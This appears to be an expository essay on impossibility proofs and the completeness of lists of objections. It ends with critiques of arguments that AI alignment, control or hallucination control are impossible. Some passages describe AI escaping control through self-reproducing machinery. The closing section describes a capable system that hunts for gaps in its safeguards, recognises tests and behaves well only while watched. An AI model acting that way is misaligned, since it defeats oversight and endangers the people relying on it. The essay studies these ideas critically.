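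Even a long and active search can mislead. Computer scientists have tried since the 1960s to multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers, with fewer arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method needs about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. By 1990 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.38, and over the following decades they lowered it by only about another hundredth. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, although the slow progress before it might have suggested that little further improvement was possible.

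### Lists that a proof makes complete

A proof can show that a list of cases leaves nothing out. Suppose someone ranks six jobs from 1, the worst, to 6, the best. She also wants to rank sets of jobs, not knowing which job in a set she would get. Two conditions seem reasonable:

- Adding a job that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
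- If one set is better than another, adding the same new job to both never reverses their order.

Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved in 1984 that no complete and transitive ranking of the sets meets both conditions. As a first step, the conditions imply that a set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst jobs. For example, {1, 2} is better than {1}, so {1, 2, 3} is at least as good as {1, 3}. Also, {3} is better than {2, 3}, so {1, 3} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3}. The two sets are therefore equally good.

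Now compare {4} with {2, 5}:

- Suppose {4} is better. Adding job 1 to both makes {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}, which is as good as {1, 5}. But {1, 5} is better than {1, 4}, because adding job 5 to {1, 4} improves it.
- Suppose {2, 5} is better. Adding job 6 to both makes {2, 6} at least as good as {4, 6}. But adding job 2 to {4, 6} makes it worse, so {2, 6} is worse than {4, 6}.
- Suppose they are equally good. Since {4} is better than {3}, so is {2, 5}. Adding job 6 makes {2, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}, although adding job 2 to {3, 6} makes it worse.

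A complete ranking must put {4} above, below or level with {2, 5}, so there is no further case. If we drop completeness, there is a fourth possibility, a preferential gap, which avoids the impossibility. For example, we can rank one set above another only when its best and worst jobs are both at least as good as the other's and at least one of them is better. This rule leaves {4} and {2, 5} unranked and meets both conditions. The three cases were exhaustive only for complete rankings, the mathematical object that Kannai and Peleg had chosen to represent preferences. The classification of welfare comparisons that grew out of Sen's work is also exhaustive only for the mathematical object chosen to represent welfare.

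Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss automated the search for theorems of this kind in 2011. They first proved that if the conditions can be written in a certain logical form, an impossibility for a small number of objects also holds for every larger number, so a computer only has to check small cases. With six objects there are 63 non-empty sets and 63 × 63 = 3,969 statements of the form "this set is at least as good as that one". A program called a SAT solver determines whether these statements can be assigned true or false in a way that satisfies all the conditions.

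Geist and Endriss took 20 conditions from the literature, which can be combined in more than a million ways, and searched the combinations for impossibilities with up to eight objects. They found 84 impossibility theorems, some known and some new. Such a search also shows which conditions we could drop to make a ranking possible again. Within its limits, it does not depend on anyone's imagination. But people chose the 20 conditions, and the search cannot find one that nobody has written down. It would also miss an impossibility that first appears with nine objects.

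### What a proof checker can close

The premises of a valid proof are a complete list of possible objections, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of them. But ordinary proofs can leave premises unstated, as Cauchy's did. A proof checker such as Lean prevents this. If someone had formalized Cauchy's proof with a definition of "polyhedron" that allowed cylinders, step 2 would not have passed Lean's check until they proved that the faces could be divided into triangles.

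A list of objections can be incomplete even if it covers every premise, because rejecting a premise leaves open what to replace it with. Dardashti gives the example of probability. A physicist who rejects its standard axioms can weaken the rule for adding probabilities or allow negative ones, and each choice needs separate investigation. A premise may also combine several assumptions. In 1984 Jon Jarrett split a condition in Bell's argument into the assumptions that Alice's result does not depend on Bob's setting and that it does not depend on Bob's result. Rejecting the original condition requires giving up only one of them.

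Formal checking can rule out the objection that a proof overlooked a step. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes a proof, added by OpenAI in November 2026, that no method has an exponent below 9/4. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, so this impossibility theorem went against expert opinion. But because OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, anyone who still hopes for 2 can't appeal to an overlooked step.

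The theorem rules out a specific goal concerning the exponent, which describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows as matrices become very large, ignoring constant factors. An engineer who wants faster software could still look for faster methods for matrices of a particular size, ways to spend less time moving numbers in and out of memory, or methods for special matrices, such as those that consist mostly of zeros.

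Proofs about software have limits of the same kind. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. One group of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

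Each qualification in that sentence marks a case that the proofs leave open. A longer input or interference between threads might cause a crash, and a program could return a wrong answer without any memory error. But the proofs cover every input within the stated limits, and because those limits are explicit, users know where they still need other evidence.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

No proof can show that critics have thought of every objection to an informal premise or a bridge claim, but it may be possible to estimate how many they have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Laboratories applied this method, called capture-recapture, to the faults that reviewers find in software designs.

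Suppose one reviewer finds 12 objections to an argument and another finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first one's objections. If her 10 are also two-thirds of all the objections there are, the total is 15. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so about one is missing. If they had shared only 3 objections, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 / 3 = 40. They would have found 19, so about 21 would be missing.

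The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently, and that an objection found by one is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. But some objections are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 10 easy ones, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 11, and about 8.3 of these are found by both. The method then estimates a total of about 15 instead of 30. Shared training makes the underestimate worse, because the estimate leaves out objections that neither reviewer could think of. High overlap can therefore mean either that the list is nearly complete or that the reviewers think alike.

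Engineers know this problem from physical systems. Slovic and colleagues describe a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. The systems were meant to fail independently, and a calculation that assumed this would have been far too optimistic.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for mathematical objections and the other only for philosophical ones, they will share few even if each has found nearly everything in her own field. They will also appear to share few if they word the same objections so differently that nobody recognises the matches. The estimate is also less certain when the numbers are small. In the example with 3 shared objections, one more would have lowered the estimate from 40 to 30, and one fewer would have raised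 it to 60. Low overlap between reviewers of similar background is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but high overlap is only weak evidence that they can stop.

### Doubts about safety cases

Engineers have to judge whether they have found every objection whenever they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They call a possible reason to reject part of the argument a defeater. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, say that every known defeater should be answered and that reviewers should be confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. This resembles the standard for a closed argument but is easier to meet, because doubts that would not change the decision can stay unresolved.

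AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues struggled to quantify their confidence in the conclusion, but the attempt helped them improve the argument. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and used a panel of language models to estimate the probability that individual claims were true.

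Language models can also look for defeaters. In 2024 Usman Gohar and colleagues tested this on safety cases for two systems, and reported that the models found known defeaters and plausible new ones. A model can read an argument many times at little cost and does not get bored, so it may well catch premises that a human reviewer would miss.

However, different models often make the same mistakes, so they can't be counted as independent reviewers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used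 questions with known answers rather than searches for hidden premises, but its results suggest that a capture-recapture estimate based on several leading models would be too low. A mixed panel of models and people from different fields would probably share fewer blind spots.

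## Since 2023: arguments that AI alignment is impossible

Thornley's shutdown theorem and Mishra's argument from Arrow's theorem concern particular kinds of agent or training. Other writers have argued since 2023 that no method can make advanced AI safe. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they mean by "safe", which ranges from a lasting guarantee against extinction to doing no harm on any possible input.

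### When every proposed goal has a loophole

A less formal argument appears in many introductions to AI risk. Someone proposes a goal for a very capable AI system, such as making as many paperclips as possible without displeasing anyone. A critic replies that the system could inject everyone with drugs that cause pleasure. The proposer forbids injections, and the critic suggests knockout gas. After a few more rounds, they conclude that no goal is safe.

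One opponent of this argument calls its hidden premise the unbeatability hypothesis, which is that the chance of the system taking over the world never falls below some high level, however many constraints people add. But each objection shows only that one proposal has a flaw, and the next flaw may be much harder to exploit. If successive proposals lower the chance of a takeover from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the process looks more like debugging than proof of impossibility.

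The same opponent suggests asking an AI system for at most a million paperclips, made within a year for under $10,000 and without causing any deaths. A takeover would then have to meet the same limits. A critic may still find a loophole, but would also have to show that the system could use it and that doing so would be easier than running a paperclip factory.

The unbeatability hypothesis could still be true, because the chance of a takeover might level off at 70%. Constraints can also make a system less useful. For example, a system that cares only about the next minute will not plan a long project. A loophole too difficult for one system to exploit may be easy for a more capable one. Besides choosing a safe goal, developers must train a system that actually has it. Past failures to find a safe goal count against safe goals in general only if there is reason to expect later proposals to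 fail too.

### Control that has to last

Remmelt (2023), in *The Control Problem*, offers such a reason, and credits it to the systems theorist Forrest Landry. The argument concerns AI machinery that can maintain and reproduce its own parts without human help:

1. The machinery needs conditions that people could not survive. Making computer chips, for instance, takes extreme heat.
2. Parts whose effects on their surroundings happen to help them persist and multiply will become more common, even if no system plans this.
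3. Control works by detecting and correcting effects, and no controller can handle more than a tiny share of all the effects the machinery has.
4. Selection will therefore overwhelm control in the end, and the machinery will make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

The weak point is the step from 3 to 4. A controller only has to keep the dangerous effects within limits, not handle every effect. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules.

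In the comments on *The Control Problem*, a reader called Mitchell accepted that selection pressure was real but saw no proof that it must always overcome attempts to control it. Mitchell thought that some minds in some worlds would control it and others would not. A superintelligent system might have so many redundant safeguards that they would practically never all fail at once. Mitchell also gave the example of India, where society has for generations declined to exploit sacred cows for meat.

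Remmelt answered that redundancy works in aircraft because engineers know what has to stay safe, whereas learning machinery keeps changing in ways its original safeguards were not designed to handle. That is a good reason to doubt any particular safeguard. But Remmelt also asked critics to show that selection is simple enough for the machinery to model and correct. This reverses the burden of proof, because someone who claims that control is impossible has to show that selection is too complex for that.

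Mitchell concluded that the argument could at best show that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not in logic. Remmelt replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be so, but a practical argument needs estimates of how quickly selection would act and how often safeguards would fail. Remmelt had also listed famous problems that nobody had solved. Another commenter pointed out that researchers had proved them impossible or solved them in a relaxed form, and hoped for similar progress on AI.

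In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, a 2025 discussion, Remmelt asks for a guarantee that the probability of avoiding human extinction stays above some high level, not that the risk is zero. How hard this is depends on how long the guarantee must last. A constant risk of one in a million per year adds up to about 0.05% over 500 years, but about 63% over a million years. If the risk instead halved every century, the total would never exceed twice the risk in the first century. An argument for inevitable extinction must therefore show that the risk does not fall quickly enough.

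"Control" is also ambiguous. A reply in *Designing for Perpetual Control* distinguishes people controlling a population of superintelligent systems from that population controlling itself. According to the reply, the first is infeasible, but humanity also keeps learning and has to control itself, so the same logic would apply to us. Remmelt rejects such comparisons because people depend on the environment they might damage, while the machinery would not depend on the environment we need.

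### No harm on any input

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that proofs from five areas of mathematics show that alignment rests on a contradiction. Yao describes an AI system by its policy, the rule that maps inputs to outputs, and calls a policy perfectly safe only if it does no harm on any possible input. The alignment error is the share of inputs on which the policy does harm.

Yao begins by arguing that people use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot list. To teach a system to be safe, they would need examples that cover every rule, and to produce those examples they would need the list they cannot write. But networks learn to recognise cats from a sample of pictures, although nobody can list the rules for what a cat looks like. The contradiction arises only if the network has to get every case right.

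Yao also proves that perfect safety is hard to verify. The proof takes a logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables and constructs a policy that does harm exactly when the variables' values make the formula false. The policy is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* combinations of values. A fast method for checking every policy would also decide whether any such formula is always true. Nobody knows a fast method for that, and most computer scientists think none exists. As with Rice's theorem, designers may still be able to build policies that are easy to check.

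Yao says that the result also covers realistic safety limits, such as an error rate of one in a billion, for any sufficiently complex system. However, the proof covers such a limit only for sufficiently simple systems. A formula that is false for only one of its 2^*m* input combinations gives an error rate of 1/2^*m*, so the proof covers only limits smaller than that. One in a billion is smaller only if *m* is 29 or less, and there are then at most about 537 million inputs, which a computer could check one by one.

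Testers could instead estimate the error rate by sampling. About three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a billion. These tests would be expensive and would require inputs like those in real use and a reliable way to recognise harm.

**Rarity.** Yao next claims that safe networks have no volume in the space of all parameter settings, just as a line has no area. Yao gives each network a safety margin that varies continuously with its parameters, and argues that some change to the parameters will always use the margin up. But that change may be large, and to show that the safe networks have no volume, the proof would have to consider arbitrarily small changes. If one network has some margin to spare, every sufficiently similar network is safe too, and together these networks do have volume.

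In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Random choice would therefore find a safe policy about once every 270 tries, without any training, although Yao presents the result as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare. The share would probably be much smaller for large networks and stricter hazard limits.

Yao argues that training will almost never reach a safe policy, but assumes as an axiom that the set of safe policies is extremely thin, and treats training as a path with no tendency to head towards it. Rarity matters less when developers search for what they want. A marble dropped into a bowl settles near the lowest point, one of infinitely many, because it follows the slope. Training also follows a slope, which may lead somewhere unsafe if developers reward the wrong behaviour, but counting policies cannot show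 whether it does.

The same mistake affects Yao's calculation that only one in 2^(2^*m*) policies is safe. The calculation assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is harmless. By the same calculation, only one in 2^(2^64) rules correctly gives the last binary digit of the sum of two 32-bit numbers, but every ordinary computer can apply that rule.

Yao points out that a system would need over a million real-world samples to have a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster. This is a difficulty for disasters that nobody has imagined, but a system can train in advance for those that people can imagine, just as pilots practise engine failures in simulators. A further theorem about learning from data assumes that safe policies have no volume. Yao's proof of that claim fails, so this theorem fails too, although Yao calls the five lines of proof independent.

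**Universal methods.** Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. A simple counterexample is the technique of replacing whatever system we have with one that always refuses. If refusing is harmless, the result is perfectly safe, whatever the original system was. It is useless, but Yao's definition of safety does not require usefulness. Melo and colleagues' filter applies the same idea to individual outputs.

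Yao says that the results are not a declaration of impossibility. Yao's suggested ways forward include limiting what systems can do and designing systems that are safe by construction.

### When "catastrophe" means a sudden change

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues from instability instead. A universal approximator is a family of functions that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Neural networks form such a family if they can be large enough. In the paper, a "catastrophe" is in effect a place where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and a system is safe where this does not happen.

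Catastrophes in this sense can be harmless, or even useful. A drug pump that delivers a dose of 10 milligrams but blocks one of 10.1 changes its behaviour suddenly, and this protects the patient. A pump whose overdoses grew gradually with the number entered would have no catastrophes, but it could still harm the patient.

Yao claims that almost every sufficiently complex, randomly chosen network has catastrophes nearly everywhere. The claim relies on a theorem about singularities, places where a smooth map folds. But Hassler Whitney proved in 1955 that when a typical smooth map takes one plane to another, its folds lie along curves, with isolated sharper points called cusps. These singularities do not fill the plane, and the output does not jump at a fold.

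Most networks are made of many linear pieces, and Yao counts the boundaries between the pieces as catastrophes. The output does not jump at these boundaries either. For example, the function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged has a bend at 0, but the inputs −0.001 and 0.001 give outputs of 0 and 0.001.

Yao then moves from random networks to all useful ones, arguing that a family of networks able to approximate any function can also approximate unstable functions. But this does not show that every network in the family is unstable, and a trained network is a single member that developers did not pick at random.

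Yao cites adversarial examples to show that useful networks must be unstable. These are inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change a model's output drastically. Yao infers from this serious weakness that real-world tasks require such instability. But if a person cannot see any difference between two pictures, the right answer is normally the same for both, so a network that did the task better would give that answer for both.

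Yao dismisses whole research programmes, including interpretability and automated safety checks, because any system able to do such work would itself have catastrophes. But an inspector who makes some mistakes can still find most faults, and a proof checker can be much simpler than the system that wrote the proof. Yao also asks how people can operate safely with systems that nobody can perfectly control, which assumes that some adequate kind of safety is possible.

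### Hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents false or unsupported statements as fact. Researchers have proved theorems about hallucination and measured how often it happens, so hallucination is a useful case for testing what such proofs imply.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. In its revised form, the main theorem concerns four goals:

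- Each part reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The answer carries no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- Every part with relevant knowledge finds it worthwhile to contribute.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

If the model is to choose the best answer and truthful reporting is to be every part's best strategy, auction theory determines how to credit or charge each part. The goal about confidence also requires the credits and charges to add up to zero. Karpowicz proves that they cannot when all the parts compete to assert the same fact.

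Suppose two parts have the same fact, which adds 1 to the value of the answer. The amount to be balanced is 0 if neither reports it and 1 if one or both do. The accounts balance only if this amount is a sum of two terms, each depending on just one part's report. In any such sum, the amounts for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the amounts for "only the first" and "only the second". Here the first total is 1 and the second is 2, so the accounts cannot balance. If the two parts have different facts worth 1 each, both totals are 2, and the accounts can balance.

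Karpowicz describes several ways to avoid this result. The theorem requires honesty to be the best strategy for each part, whatever the others do. If honesty only has to be best on average, methods published in 1979, one of them by Arrow, make the accounts balance exactly. The obstacle also disappears if a single answer can express all the relevant truth. Other changes only move the obstacle. For example, if a system shows users passages from trusted documents before a language model summarises them, the same trade-offs return in the summary.

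The larger difficulty is getting from the theorem to false statements. Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence, and stresses that an answer with excess confidence may be correct. In one example, a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", yet its accounting imbalance under a related theorem about transformers is still 5.563. Dividing the model into different parts changes this number without changing any output. The theorems therefore set no minimum rate of false answers.

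Karpowicz also proposes checking whether a chosen body of evidence implies everything in an answer. A program can do this if the answer contains finitely many claims and the program can decide whether the evidence implies each one. But support is different from truth. If the evidence about Australia never mentions its capital, "Canberra" is true but unsupported. And if the evidence includes the false statement that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, it supports the claim that water boils at 100°C on the summit of Everest, where it boils at about 70°C.

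Some results set a minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, must hallucinate at least as often as the fraction of facts it saw exactly once in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues pointed out that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. For example, a program that looked up questions in a database, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would not hallucinate.

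Kalai and colleagues partly blamed the way people score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a model loses nothing by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. Declining too often is also a problem, because a model that declines every question is useless.

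Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it fails to answer a question correctly. It calls this the hallucination rate. Suppose two models each fail to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a hallucination rate of 60% gives 36 wrong answers, and the one with a rate of 5% gives 3.

A proof that the hallucination rate can never be exactly zero leaves room for large improvements. Karpowicz notes that training with human feedback has lowered measured hallucination rates in the settings tested, although it does not guarantee correct answers. Karpowicz also cites two compatible theoretical results. Xu and colleagues showed that language models cannot learn every computable function, and concluded that they must hallucinate somewhere. Suzuki and colleagues showed that enough good training data can make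 hallucinations statistically negligible. Both results can hold because the questions a model is certain to fail on may be ones that people hardly ever ask.

### When one failure is too many

For many purposes, a system only has to be good enough. Yao cites self-driving cars as a failure because they cannot follow every traffic law and local custom perfectly. They do still make mistakes, and some have driven into construction sites. But the driverless-car company Waymo has found in its own analyses that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

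Some systems leave less room for error. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would fail every 11.6 days. That would be intolerable if every failure were a catastrophe, but Yao counts any harm as an error, so catastrophes could be much rarer.

Yao's strongest argument is that a low average error rate is reassuring only when dangerous inputs turn up by chance. A capable system with the wrong goal may look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, and it may behave well in tests and badly afterwards. A weakness that affects one input in a billion could then cause a failure on the first day. If that failure is irreversible, developers cannot learn from it as aircraft designers have learned from crashes.

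This raises the standard developers have to meet but doesn't show that they can't meet it. A system that is not looking for weaknesses in its safeguards does not have to be harmless on every possible input. Developers would still need evidence that their system is not looking for such weaknesses, and that evidence can be misleading if the model recognises tests. If they cannot get good enough evidence and a failure would be irreversible, they have a strong reason not to deploy the system, even though nobody has proved that safety is impossible.
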